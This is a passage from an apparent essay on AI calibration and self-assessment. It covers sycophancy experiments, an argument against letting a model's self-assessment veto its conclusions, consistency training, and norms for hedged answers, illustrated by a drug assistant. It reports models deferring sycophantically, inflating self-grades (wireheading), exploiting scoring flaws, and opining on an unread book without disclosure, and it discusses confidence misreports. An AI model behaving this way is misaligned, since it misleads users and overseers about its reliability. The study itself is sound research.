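The researchers also told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference to how much the models agreed with users. A model that agreed just to win approval should have agreed less in private, so the result is good evidence that the models weren't adjusting their answers to the audience. It doesn't show where the deference came from, because training that rewarded agreement could have taught the models to agree even when the user wouldn't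 see the answer.

If sycophancy is partly an excess of something useful, reducing it may also do some harm. Shapira and colleagues included questions that the models had got wrong and suggested the right answers to them, so that half of all suggestions were right. Opus 5 resisted the user's suggestions much more than Sonnet 5 did, adopting 21% of them compared with 78%, but it also adopted only 27% of the suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 must therefore have rejected at least 46% of the right suggestions from those sources, while Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all of their suggestions, right or wrong. Telling models not to defer to the user also made them less responsive to reliable sources.

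Pressure from users can still override evidence, at least in smaller models. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open models on how much confidence scientists had expressed in claims about the climate. Mistral-7B was right 53% of the time with no supporting text. When the user said that leading climate scientists favoured a different answer, its accuracy fell to 4%. Adding a summary of the evidence raised this to 38%, and also including the scientists' own account of their confidence raised it to 59%. In the Llama 3 family, appeals to authority did little harm, but an "are you sure?" challenge cut accuracy from 32% to 15%. A sycophancy test that uses only one kind of pressure may therefore miss the kind that most affects a particular model.

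### Losing confidence without changing the answer

These results are a good reason not to have models change their answers whenever someone objects. They are much weaker evidence against the conciliatory view, which is about how confident to be. In the earlier example, the model is right on 900 of 1,000 questions and its colleague is right on 80%. They disagree on 260 questions, and the model is right on 180 of these, or 69%. It should therefore keep all its answers but lower its confidence from 90% to 69% when they disagree, and raise it to about 97% when they agree.

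If it did this, its accuracy would stay at 90% and its Brier score on the disputed questions would improve from 0.26 to 0.21. If it reversed all 260 disputed answers, it would be right on only 80 of them. On the conciliatory view, the model should reverse its answer only if the colleague is more likely than the model to be right when they disagree. By this standard, Gemma conciliated too much.

A study that counts only reversals can miss even perfect conciliation, because a fall in confidence from 90% to 69% leaves the answer unchanged. Tang and Lin compared the scores that Llama and Mistral gave to "yes" and "no". Disagreement moved the scores towards the other assistant's answer, and the expert label moved them further. Yet the scores still favoured the first answer in 63% of Llama's reversals after expert disagreement and 27% of Mistral's. The models chose their words partly at random,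 so they sometimes gave the answer they had scored lower.

A reasonable loss of confidence can do harm if it leads the model to switch answers at random. Suppose the model in the example correctly lowers its confidence to 69% on the 260 disputed questions. If it always gives the answer it considers more likely, it will get 180 right. If it instead picks each answer at random in proportion to its confidence, it will switch 31% of the time, whether its first answer was right or wrong, and can expect to get about 149 right.

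## Whether a model's self-assessment should overrule its answer

A model can also raise doubts about its own answers. Suppose an AI agent examines a software library and correctly concludes that attackers could exploit one of its functions. A second system, which has an excellent record of catching mistakes, warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but it can't point to an error. When the agent assesses its own work, it accepts the warning and judges that its conclusion isn't justified, but it continues to believe the conclusion. Should its developers have prevented this?

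Agolli uses this case to argue against a rule he calls Self-Assessment Authority, which requires an agent to give up a belief whenever it judges, in assessing itself, that the belief isn't justified. Developers could implement the rule as a veto that withdraws every conclusion the model judges unjustified.

### The case for a veto

A ban on epistemic akrasia isn't enough to justify letting an agent's self-assessment overrule its belief, because the agent could also satisfy the ban by keeping the belief and giving up the self-assessment, as Titelbaum would advise here.

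Agolli thinks the best defence of the veto is that it is a good policy. An agent that can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones must either keep all the conclusions it is warned about or give them all up. When most warnings are accurate, giving them all up does better, whatever rationality requires in a particular case. Lasonen-Aarnio similarly criticises people who are disposed to ignore warnings. She thinks people can't normally manage the ideal disposition, which would be to give way only to accurate warnings. For example, climbers who double-checked their equipment only when they had made a mistake would have to be sensitive to mistakes they hadn't noticed.

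The defence fails if an agent can tell the two kinds of warning apart well enough to do better than it would by always deferring, even if it sometimes confuses them.

### A signal the self-assessment can't use

Agolli argues that a language model may be sensitive to its own errors but unable to use that sensitivity when it judges its reasoning, as we usually assume people can. He distinguishes the information a model contains, the information that affects which answers it keeps, and the information available to its self-assessment. In a model he calls dissociated, an internal signal of sound reasoning helps determine which conclusions the model keeps when challenged, but its self-assessment has neither access to that signal nor evidence of how often those conclusions are sound.

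There is some evidence for each part of this. On one dataset, Orgad and colleagues' probe of a model's activations scored 0.85 at telling right answers from wrong ones, while asking the model scored 0.74. Kumaran and colleagues found that answer probabilities predicted which answers Gemma would abandon when challenged. Agolli also cites an experiment in which Jack Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into models' activations and asked the models about their internal states. Even under the best conditions, the most capable models succeeded only about 20% of the time. Agolli grants that none of this shows that any current model is dissociated.

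### A thousand warned conclusions

To show what dissociation could do, he imagines an agent that has received warnings about 1,000 of its conclusions. In 900 cases the warning is accurate and the conclusion is ill-founded, meaning it came from defective reasoning. The other 100 conclusions are well-founded. The agent gains a point for each well-founded conclusion it keeps, loses a point for each ill-founded one it keeps, and scores nothing for those it gives up. We also assume that the well-founded conclusions are true and the ill-founded ones are false.

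An agent that always defers scores 0, and one that always keeps its conclusions scores 100 − 900 = −800, so an agent without a signal should defer. But suppose the agent has a signal that is present in 95% of the well-founded cases and 5% of the ill-founded ones. If it keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it keeps 95 well-founded and 45 ill-founded ones and scores 95 − 45 = 50.

In general, following the signal is better than deferring if

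P(signal | well-founded) / P(signal | ill-founded) > (1 − π)w / (πv),

where π is the proportion of warned conclusions that are well-founded, v is the gain from keeping a well-founded one, and w is the loss from keeping an ill-founded one. Here the signal has to be more than 9 times as likely in well-founded cases, and it is 19 times as likely. As with the break-even rule for revising answers, the threshold depends on how many conclusions were good to begin with.

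So far, the self-assessment has used only the warnings. Agolli now adds a cue, such as the result of a fallible check on one inference, that the self-assessment uses but the agent's process for keeping conclusions doesn't.

| Signal | Cue | Well-founded | Ill-founded | Agent's decision | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 38 | 1 | Keep | Approve |
| Present | Absent | 57 | 44 | Keep | Reject |
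| Absent | Present | 2 | 19 | Give up | Approve |
| Absent | Absent | 3 | 836 | Give up | Reject |

The self-assessment has no access to the signal, so it is based only on the cue. It approves all 60 conclusions where the cue is present, 40 of which are well-founded, and rejects all 940 where the cue is absent, 60 of which are well-founded. It is therefore correct for 40 + 880 = 920 of the 1,000 conclusions.

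If the developers let the self-assessment veto the agent's conclusions, the agent's score falls from 50 to 37. The veto matters only when the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. In these 101 cases, the self-assessment wrongly rejects 57 well-founded conclusions and rightly rejects 44 ill-founded ones, a net loss of 13 points.

The self-assessment's 92% accuracy comes mostly from conclusions that the agent would have given up anyway. A spellchecker can be right about nearly every word in a document and still be wrong about most of the underlined words that a careful writer leaves alone, since many are names or technical terms. Similarly, the agent's signal identifies most of the well-founded conclusions that the self-assessment wrongly rejects.

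### Checking disputed conclusions

The self-assessment still provides useful information in the disputed cases. Conclusions that the agent keeps are ill-founded in 1 of 39 cases when the self-assessment approves them and in 44 of 101 when it rejects them. Suppose that the agent must also decide whether to report each conclusion, with the same gains and losses, and that a check that deducts 0.2 points would stop every ill-founded report.

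Reporting all 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would score 57 − 44 = 13, while checking them first would score 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. For the 39 approved conclusions, checking would lower the score from 37 to 30.2. The agent therefore does best if it keeps all 140 conclusions in its reasoning and checks only the disputed ones before reporting them.

Agolli proposes replacing Self-Assessment Authority with a principle he calls Comparative Authority. When an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, the conclusion deserves scrutiny, but the self-assessment should be able to withdraw it only if there is evidence that this improves the agent's judgment in such cases. He also wants developers to give the self-assessment the information it lacks, either the signal itself or a record of how often the conclusions the agent keeps are well-founded. Using such a record isn't bootstrapping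 if someone has compared those conclusions with the facts. With either kind of information, the self-assessment would rate the 101 disputed conclusions as more likely than not to be well-founded, and the agent would no longer be akratic.

### Rewarding agreement

Developers could instead reward an agent whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree, and let training determine which of them changes. Agolli objects that agreement can make an agent worse. In one of his examples, an auditing agent sees two entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in this ledger aren't unique. The agent correctly rejects the conclusion in its self-assessment but keeps it anyway. Training could produce agreement by teaching the agent to approve the mistake in its self-assessment. Agolli uses the term "echo" for a self-assessment that approves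 whatever conclusion the agent keeps.

He also compares two agents that look identical to anyone who sees only how accurate the warnings are, which conclusions each agent keeps, and what its self-assessment says. Each agent has 1,000 warned conclusions, 100 of them well-founded, and keeps 140, while its self-assessment rejects all 1,000. In the first agent, 95 of the 140 kept conclusions are well-founded, so a veto would lower its score from 50 to 0. In the second, only 45 are, so a veto would raise its score from −50 to 0. Turning the self-assessment into an echo would raise the number of correct assessments from 900 to 950 in the first agent and lower it to 850 in the second. Developers can't tell from the disagreement alone which agent they have.

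An agent can even become less consistent as it improves. If the auditing agent at first missed the mistake about the invoice when assessing itself, and later learned to catch it, its self-assessment would conflict with its conclusion until it also learned to withdraw that conclusion.

Experiments on related kinds of training support some of these worries. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) rewarded two models according to the grades the models gave their own work. The grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy, especially on summaries. The grades were less inflated when they did not affect the rewards, though the models could still be somewhat overconfident.

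In another method, developers reward a model for giving the answer it gives most often. Suppose the drug assistant says "they interact" in nine runs out of ten. This method pushes it towards ten out of ten, whether or not the drugs interact. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence sharpen its initial preferences in this way. They found that performance rose and then fell, although training on small datasets avoided the collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes one cause of collapse. A habit that moves all answers in the same direction, such as a preference for a particular number, earns rewards from every problem at once. Models that were confident at the start never collapsed.

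Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency training methods on 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The training generally made the models less likely to exploit flaws in how their work was scored. But it tended to make them more sycophantic, for example more likely to confirm a user's wrong answer to a simple arithmetic problem. Depending on the method, only 12 to 42% of training runs reduced sycophancy. The researchers suggest that consistency training removes unstable faults and strengthens stable ones.

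None of these methods rewards agreement between a conclusion and a judgment about whether that conclusion is justified, so they support Agolli's objection only indirectly.

### The self-consistency proposal

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, recommend training models on how their responses to related prompts fit together. Their basic objective is to maximize the average value of a consistency score,

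E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)],

where x₁ and x₂ are related prompts and y₁ and y₂ are the model's responses. To reduce sycophancy, for example, developers could ask the same question twice with different hints about the user's opinion. The score would be 0 if the answers matched and −1 if they didn't. A model that gave the same wrong answer both times would get full marks, so this objective rewards agreement.

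Pres and colleagues want developers to combine consistency training with ordinary training on correct answers or outside rewards, to rule out trivial solutions. They also warn that a model could become consistent by being so cautious that it never says anything it might contradict.

Their proposal for calibration is different because it rewards accuracy. The model states the probability that it will answer a question correctly, then answers it several times. The developers compare this probability with the proportion of right answers, using a scoring rule that favours honest estimates. As Pres and colleagues note, this requires an answer key. Agolli's objection doesn't apply to this part of the proposal, but calibrating a model this way wouldn't produce the kind of self-assessment he wants either. A single probability for the question doesn't separate the right answers from the wrong ones,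 and the answer key doesn't show whether the reasoning behind an answer was sound.

Another part of the proposal is to have a model grade its own work and to train it to produce more of what it grades highly. Like the veto, this gives authority to the self-assessment. Pres and colleagues say that this training depends on good work being easier to recognise than to produce. Recent results cast doubt on whether that is true of reasoning. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, gave nine reasoning models maths problems, and every model solved at least 94.7% of them. They also asked the models to grade solutions that reached a valid answer through flawed reasoning, for example by arguing in a circle or leaving out an essential step. Claude Fable 5 did best, catching 83.4% of the flawed solutions, while GPT-5 caught 51.6%. People solved about 81% of an easier set of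 problems and caught about 75% of the flawed solutions.

The models often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answer matched, and then overlooked the flaw or made up a justification for it. Some of the flaws are debatable, since a missing step may be a fault of presentation rather than reasoning, and people also did poorly on those solutions. But if a model's self-assessment mostly confirms answers it can already produce, training it to agree with that self-assessment won't teach it to recognise bad reasoning.

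### The stipulated numbers

Agolli says that his example depends on numbers he chose. One assumption is that keeping an ill-founded conclusion loses as many points as keeping a well-founded one gains. If it loses w times as many, keeping the 101 disputed conclusions adds 57 − 44w to the score, which is negative once w is greater than about 1.3. At w = 1.5, the agent scores 95 − 67.5 = 27.5 by following the signal and 38 − 1.5 = 36.5 with a veto. A wrong answer from the drug assistant can injure a patient, so a veto might be an improvement there even if the assistant had a signal this good. Comparative Authority would allow that veto if the developers had evidence that it helped.

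The signal's discrimination score would also be very high, at 0.95, whereas Kumaran's probe for correct answers in Gemma 4 scored 0.66. A yes-or-no signal with a discrimination score of 0.66 might be present in 66% of well-founded cases and 34% of ill-founded ones. An agent that followed it would keep 66 well-founded conclusions and 306 ill-founded ones, and score −240, much worse than if it deferred.

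Some probes do score as well as Agolli's signal. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) report that a probe scored 0.95 on a small Qwen model's solutions to maths problems, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. On average, the model gave its wrong solutions a confidence of 4.55 out of 5 and its right ones 4.87. But when Yuan and colleagues used the probe to choose among 12 attempts at each problem, the chosen answers were right 62% of the time. Choosing at random gave 56%, and taking the most common answer gave 75%. The probe may therefore have been better at recognising hard problems than bad attempts at the same problem.

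Yuan and colleagues also tried to improve the model's reasoning by changing its activations. They had little success and concluded that the signal doesn't cause good reasoning. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) likewise found no consistent improvement. These results don't rule out Agolli's hypothesis, because a signal that can't fix bad reasoning could still affect which conclusions a model keeps.

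### Sound reasoning or a correct answer

All these probes predict whether an answer is correct, but Agolli's argument requires a signal of sound reasoning, which he says no study has yet measured. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026) describes a detector designed to recognise valid reasoning, but even that detector learned from correct and incorrect answers. It also worked on factual questions, which its developers take as a sign that it tracks correctness.

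Sun and colleagues came closer to testing for soundness, because their flawed solutions had valid answers. Probes of four open models found that the models had some representation of valid reasoning but didn't reliably represent these solutions as invalid. When the researchers replaced the activations for a valid final answer with those for an invalid one, the models' verdicts often flipped, so the answer was affecting how the models judged the reasoning. The models were judging solutions written by others, so a model may still have a better signal of whether its own reasoning is sound.

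Agolli's claim may need a small qualification, because *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites work that traced a model's internal computations to determine whether individual reasoning steps were valid. But researchers haven't yet shown that this information affects which conclusions a model keeps after a warning, or that the model can't use it in its self-assessment.

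Developers who care only about correct answers could do without a signal of whether the reasoning was sound. If a signal identifies correct answers well enough, letting the model's self-assessment veto its answers could discard many correct ones, even when the self-assessment correctly judges the reasoning to be poor. This would be a practical argument against the veto, but it wouldn't show that the model was good at recognising sound reasoning.

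### A conciliationist reply

A conciliationist can accept the worked example and keep her view by counting the signal as further higher-order evidence. Anton should lower his confidence when he hears about the mushrooms, but raise it again if a reliable test shows that his reasoning is unimpaired. Likewise, once the agent takes account of the warning, the cue and the signal, the probability that a disputed conclusion is well-founded is 57/101, or about 56%. The self-assessment rejects the conclusion only because it is based on incomplete evidence. Agolli allows for this interpretation if the signal represents whether particular steps in the reasoning succeeded, though someone would have to establish the signal's reliability without relying on the disputed conclusion.

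She also doesn't have to make the agent withdraw its answer. If it was 90% confident before the warning, it should now be 56% confident and keep the conclusion as its best guess. Agolli concedes that 56% may not be enough for outright belief. By his standard, an agent believes a conclusion only if it uses that conclusion as an unconditional premise, which would be reckless here because two independent conclusions at 56% have only about a 32% chance of both being true. But an agent that treats the conclusion only as a best guess isn't akratic.

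His example is therefore a better objection to the veto than to the conciliatory view. The veto turns a modest doubt into a complete withdrawal, using only part of the agent's information.

### Proposed experiments

The first of Agolli's four proposed tests is whether a signal distinguishes sound from defective reasoning among conclusions that came with a warning and that the self-assessment rejects. Researchers would need examples of true conclusions reached by bad reasoning and false conclusions reached by sound reasoning from misleading information. They would also need to vary the warnings' accuracy, their source's track record, and the forcefulness of their wording independently, so that a model couldn't use one as a substitute for another. In the worked example, 880 of the 940 rejected conclusions are ill-founded, so the signal has to be more than 880/60, or about 14.7, times as likely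 in well-founded cases as in ill-founded ones. A signal that passed the original threshold of 9 could therefore fail here.

In the second test, researchers would first change the signal while holding the warning fixed. If the model is dissociated, this should change which conclusions it keeps but not its self-assessment. They would then hold the signal fixed and vary the track record of whoever gives the warning. This should change the self-assessment, but the model should still keep the conclusions for which the signal is strong. If both predictions held, that would be evidence that the two judgments have separate grounds.

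The third test compares letting the self-assessment veto the answer, training the two to agree, and giving the self-assessment more information while preserving its own checks. Each approach would have a matched control with no incentive for agreement, and researchers would evaluate all of them on the same held-out investigations. Agolli predicts that a veto will make the model abandon well-founded conclusions after misleading warnings, while sharing information will reduce conflict without this loss. Training for agreement could help or harm, depending on whether it changes the conclusions or the self-assessments.

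The last test is whether training has changed the model's self-assessment or only what it reports about itself. A model might learn to say its conclusions are justified when asked, yet still be able to find an error if asked to go through the reasoning step by step.

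## What the model should say

The drug assistant still has to tell the pharmacist something, whatever it concludes about its own reliability. Philosophers of language use the term "norms of assertion" for the rules about what people may properly state outright. *Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) favours the knowledge norm, which permits you to assert something only if you know it. Other philosophers think it is enough to believe the claim, or to have evidence that makes it reasonable to believe.

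One argument for the knowledge norm is that some sentences sound wrong even though they could easily be true, such as "Jane left the party, but I don't know that she did." Adding a hedge removes the oddity: "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did." People also respond to plain statements by asking "How do you know?", which assumes that the speaker does know.

There may be no single norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* describes accounts that require knowledge in some contexts and something less demanding, such as justified belief, in others. An assistant that is only 60% confident in its answer meets neither standard. There is also good reason to apply the stricter standard if the pharmacist is about to dispense both drugs.

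### What a hedge does

Someone who doesn't know whether a claim is true can still offer a view by hedging. In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk argues that a plain statement signals by default that the speaker knows. A hedge such as "I think" or "probably" cancels that signal and indicates a weaker epistemic position. Without hedges, people with useful but inconclusive evidence would have to keep quiet or mislead their listeners.

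He proposes that speakers should make any statement, plain or hedged, only if they are in the position it signals. To say "they interact", the assistant must know that they do, but to say "they probably interact", it needs only evidence that makes an interaction probable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, when a speaker moves from a plain statement to "probably", listeners normally take this as a retreat to a weaker claim.

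A hedge also limits what the listener may conclude. If the assistant says only that the drugs might interact, the pharmacist isn't entitled to conclude from this that they do. Suppose she tells a doctor that they interact, and he asks how she knows. On van Elswyk's account, she can't refer him to the assistant, because she made a stronger claim than it did and has to defend that claim herself.

His account is about human speakers, who mostly follow the norm because they have come to value it, face criticism for breaking it, and want a good reputation. None of this clearly applies to a language model, which may have learned to use "probably" as people do without having the same reasons to use it honestly. The pharmacist therefore needs another reason to trust the assistant's wording, such as a record of how often its "probably" turned out to be right.

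van Elswyk also distinguishes two ways in which relying on a speaker can be risky. The speaker may be in a weak position, for example because she is only guessing, or she may be bad at judging what her evidence supports. Hedges warn listeners about weak positions. But the assistant's record is evidence of bad judgment, so an assistant that stays at 90% while doubting its own competence can't express that doubt just by adding "I think". It has to mention the record as well.

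### Putting forward a claim without believing it

Philosophers have a similar problem with their own work. A conciliationist who knows that equally able colleagues reject her view of free will may have to stop believing it. Can she sincerely go on defending it in print?

In *Defending Philosophy in the Face of Systematic Disagreement*, Goldberg argues that a philosopher can sincerely defend a view she doesn't believe. He thinks it is unreasonable to believe a philosophical claim when disagreement about it is deep and lasting, but that it can be reasonable to regard the claim as defensible. When everyone knows that the matter is disputed, nobody should assume that a philosopher believes the view she defends, and she is sincere as long as she regards it as defensible.

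In *Philosophy Without Belief*, Barnett imagines working on difficult maths problems and knowing that his success rate is 74%. If outright belief requires more than 75% confidence, he doesn't believe his answers. But they still seem right to him, and he reached them by his own thinking, so he can put them forward sincerely. He recommends that philosophers reach their views through what he calls insulated reasoning, in which they set aside certain doubts, such as those raised by disagreement. These doubts should still affect what they believe all things considered.

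Barnett illustrates the value of this with a team of five people who vote on a yes-or-no logic problem. One of them, Vi, is right 90% of the time, and the other four are each right 75% of the time, independently of one another. If everyone copies Vi, the team is right 90% of the time. If they each vote for the answer they reached themselves, the majority is right about 93% of the time. A member who votes against Vi is voting for an answer she now thinks is probably wrong, but the team is right more often when its members vote this way. Similarly, a pharmacist who consults several AI systems can learn more if each reports its own reading of the texts than if they all repeat the verdict of the most reliable one.

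According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attitudes like these also give conciliationists a third reply to the charge that their view undermines itself. They could hold the view without believing it, so disagreement about it wouldn't require them to give up a belief.

Goldberg's defence depends on the audience knowing how to take what they hear. A pharmacist who asks an assistant whether two drugs interact will assume that it is telling her what it thinks is true, not taking part in a debate. Daily Nous' *Publishing Philosophy One Doesn't Believe* presents an argument that researchers may publish claims they don't believe when those claims promote productive debate, but not when they add to the common stock of evidence. Buckwalter's *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing* likewise defends a norm that researchers should believe certain claims they publish.

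The pharmacist wants evidence, so an assistant that is 60% confident shouldn't tell her flatly that the drugs interact just because it finds that position defensible. It can use Barnett's distinction and say, "On my reading of the texts, they interact." That is sincere, and she can see where the claim comes from.

### Four replies to the pharmacist

Suppose the pharmacist knows nothing about the assistant's record. It could give her any of these replies:

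- **Bare answer:** "They interact."
- **Answer at 90%:** "They interact. I'm 90% confident."
- **Answer at 60%:** "They interact. I'm 60% confident."
- **Answer with grounds:** "On my reading, they interact. Here is the passage I relied on. I have given 400 answers after reading texts like this one and finding them about this convincing, and 240 were right. The errors came from misjudging the texts. You can check the answer in the hospital's own database."

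The table shows which replies each view permits, assuming that the stated confidence is a claim about the assistant's own state of mind and that the assistant read the texts correctly.

| Reply | Conciliatory | Steadfast | Level-splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | No | Yes, if 90% is enough for the norm | Perhaps, but it can't defend the answer |
| Answer at 90% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Answer at 60% | Yes | No | No |
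| Answer with grounds | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pharmacist may infer from the bare answer that the assistant knows, so she has no reason to check. If she asks how it knows, a steadfast assistant can point to the texts. An assistant with split beliefs would have to say something like "They interact, but my evidence probably doesn't support that," which sounds almost as odd as the sentence about Jane. A level-splitter could reply that the sentence breaks a rule about speaking and need not reveal an irrational belief, but the pharmacist still wouldn't know what to do with the answer.

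The assistant's stated confidence of 90% may be sincere, but the pharmacist will probably take it to mean about 40 errors in 400 such answers, and there were 160. Even if the texts support 90% in this case, as a steadfast theorist can insist, the pharmacist can't tell this case from the ones in which the assistant misread the texts, and the assistant's record suggests that it often can't either.

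If the assistant reports only that it is 60% confident, she knows how likely the answer is to be wrong but not why. The texts might be inconclusive, in which case she needs another source. Or they might be clear and the assistant bad at reading them, in which case she could settle the question by reading one paragraph herself.

The answer with grounds gives her this information without requiring the assistant to take a side in the philosophical dispute. Its main drawback is the time it takes to read, since a pharmacist with forty prescriptions to fill won't read a paragraph about each. The assistant should also quote the passage instead of summarising it, because if it has misread the passage, its summary would repeat the mistake.

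If the record gives separate figures for different kinds of drug, she can also adapt it to her own mix of questions, which she couldn't do with only the overall figure of 60%.

### Lowering only the number

Suppose the developers leave the assistant's first-order confidence at 90% and train it to say "I'm 60% confident." Is this honest?

van Elswyk's norm permits some understatement. Anyone who knows that the drugs interact also thinks that they do, so "I think they interact" is true. It may still mislead, because listeners usually infer that someone who says "I think" doesn't know. He also points out that people often hedge for their own benefit, to avoid blame or an argument, and that their listeners lose by it because they end up with less support for a belief than the speaker could have given them.

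That complaint doesn't apply here, since 60% is a better guide for the pharmacist than 90%. An assistant that is 90% confident can truthfully say "probably", because 90% is more than enough for that word. But 60% is an exact figure, so "I'm 60% confident" is false as a description of this assistant, however useful it may be.

The assistant can avoid the falsehood by making a claim about its answers rather than about itself. Benton and van Elswyk show that the same words can hedge a claim or state a probability, depending on the question. "Jane probably left" is a hedged claim about Jane if someone asks who left the party, but an unhedged claim about a probability if someone asks who *probably* left. Similarly, "60%" can express the assistant's doubt about the drugs or state a fact about its record. "Answers like this have been right about 60% of the time" is true whether the assistant is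 60% confident, 90% confident, or has no beliefs.

Lowering only the stated number is an honest correction if the assistant's first-order confidence was about 60% all along and the report was too high. It is also honest if the assistant or the screen presents the number as a record. It is a misreport if the assistant presents the number as its own confidence but still reasons and acts as if it were 90% sure.

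Such a misreport can do harm even though the number is a good guide to the drugs, because the pharmacist may also use the number to predict what the assistant will do. If she asks it to draw up a dosing schedule, she might expect it to consult a second source first because it reported 60% confidence, but it may not do so if it is really 90% confident.

When a model's first-order confidence is wrong, no single number can be both faithful and calibrated. A developer that wants both should have the model give two numbers and say what each one means.

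### Warnings and disclaimers

The company might instead print "AI can make mistakes" under every answer. Van Elswyk denies that similar phrases, such as "Don't hold me to this, but", are hedges. They reduce the speaker's responsibility but don't show listeners how good the speaker's evidence is. A disclaimer under every answer, right or wrong, also doesn't help the pharmacist decide which answers to check.

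A specific warning can help her decide which answers to check. Suppose again that half of the 400 questions were about common drugs, where the assistant is right 90% of the time, and half were about new ones, where it is right 30% of the time. It would then make 20 errors about common drugs and 140 about new ones. If the warning appeared only on answers about new drugs, she could check those 200 answers and find 140 of the 160 errors. With a general disclaimer, she would have to check about 350 randomly chosen answers to find as many.

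An informal experiment, the Doctor Fry test, shows how a model can offer general modesty instead of the one fact a user needs. The tester bought a 1977 biography of Fry, a Victorian headmaster, which had a print run of 2,000 copies and seemed never to have been digitised. He then asked GPT-5.6 Sol, at several levels of reasoning effort, what it made of the biographer's description of Fry's cricketing abilities. At every level, the model answered without disclosing that it couldn't read the book. At the highest level, it called the description slightly generous and suggested that the biographer had exaggerated out of admiration for Fry.

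The tester asked again, and this time also asked the model to show epistemic humility and avoid unsubstantiated claims. At one of the lower levels, the model admitted it couldn't access the text. At the other levels, it gave much the same opinions as before and called them "cautious" or "tentative".

This was one question about one book, so it can't show how often models behave like this. But a tentative opinion about an unread passage has no more basis than a confident one. The softened answers still violated van Elswyk's norm, because even a tentative judgment of a description implies that the speaker has seen it. If the model had said "I can't read this book", the user would have known to disregard the rest.

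The drug assistant could fail in the same way. If its developers only ask it to be humble, it may start writing "it appears that these drugs may interact" in every reply, whether the drugs are common or new. A more useful instruction would be to name the particular weakness, for example that it has often misread texts about new drugs.

### How people respond to the wording

A well-chosen hedge does nothing if the reader ignores it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how much people rely on different wordings. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each participant saw 60 hard geography questions, half in each language, with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". For each question, participants chose whether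 to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves.

When the AI's opening words expressed strong certainty, participants relied on it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They relied on it less when it hedged, and more when it opened plainly, with words such as "The answer is...". This fits the idea that a plain statement already signals knowledge, so "definitely" adds little. Developers therefore can't prevent overreliance just by removing words like "definitely", because that leaves the plain wording that people rely on most.

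To estimate the danger, Rathi and colleagues asked models exam questions and told them to include an expression of certainty or uncertainty in each answer. In English, 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. The researchers multiplied this by the rate of reliance on strong wording,

0.663 × 0.113 ≈ 7.5%,

to get the probability that someone would rely on a strongly worded answer that was wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, the figure was 25%. These estimates assume that people would rely on exam answers as often as on geography answers, and that they wouldn't notice any of the errors themselves.

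The results for Japanese show why more hedging doesn't necessarily make people rely on a model less. GPT-4o used weak expressions in 59% of its Japanese answers and only about 4% of its English ones, just as Japanese speakers ordinarily hedge more. But the same bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, presumably because hedges are so common in Japanese that they convey less doubt. If developers made a model hedge every answer, its users might learn to discount hedges in the same way.

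The participants saw only a few words of each answer and knew the questions were trivia. A pharmacist who sees a full answer and is responsible for a patient might behave differently. The models in the study also date from 2024. The study is therefore better evidence of differences in how people interpret the same degree of doubt than of how often professionals will rely on a current system.

A full explanation also has risks. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work that found people rely more on a model when it explains its answers. This would be a problem for the answer with grounds if the pharmacist read a well-written explanation and didn't open the passage. Putting the record and the passage before the explanation might reduce this risk, though the study didn't test that order.

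Van Elswyk cites experiments that offer some reassurance to developers who worry that admitting doubt will drive users away. When speakers turned out to be wrong, people found them more believable if they had expressed hesitation than if they had been confident. So a company whose users eventually discover the model's errors may lose less trust by warning them first.

### Who makes the correction

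Someone has to lower the assistant's 90% to 60%. The developers can retrain the assistant, attach a program that adjusts its numbers, or put its track record in the prompt and let it make the adjustment itself. They can also show the record to the pharmacist and let her make the correction.

Retraining can change how the assistant reasons, so it may become more careful about everything it does with an answer. But it also makes the old record out of date, so the developers have to test the new version to find out how often it is right when it says it is 90% sure. Training can also make the problem worse. Rathi and colleagues mention a proposed explanation, that models use overconfident wording because the people whose ratings guide training prefer answers that sound certain.

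An external program, or calibrator, is cheaper and easier to inspect. The developers can update it each week as new results come in, and anyone can look up how it adjusts a confidence of 90%. But it changes only the number. If the assistant has written "this is a well-documented interaction" above a displayed 60%, the pharmacist has to decide which to believe.

The assistant itself can adjust for its track record before it decides what to do, so it could consult a second source as well as report a lower number. It can also fit its wording to that number. The disadvantage is that nobody can be sure how much it will lower its confidence. It might settle on 60%, stop at 75%, or repeat the 60% from the prompt while relying on the answer as much as before.

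The pharmacist knows things that the others may not, such as the mix of drugs in her clinic. She may also know the assistant's habits. Van Elswyk describes a listener who has learned that a speaker says "probably" even when he knows something is true, and who may be more confident than "probably" would normally warrant. A pharmacist who has checked hundreds of the assistant's answers could interpret its wording the same way. But most users won't have checked that many, and they can't correct a number properly unless they know whether someone else has already corrected it.

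### Correcting the same error twice

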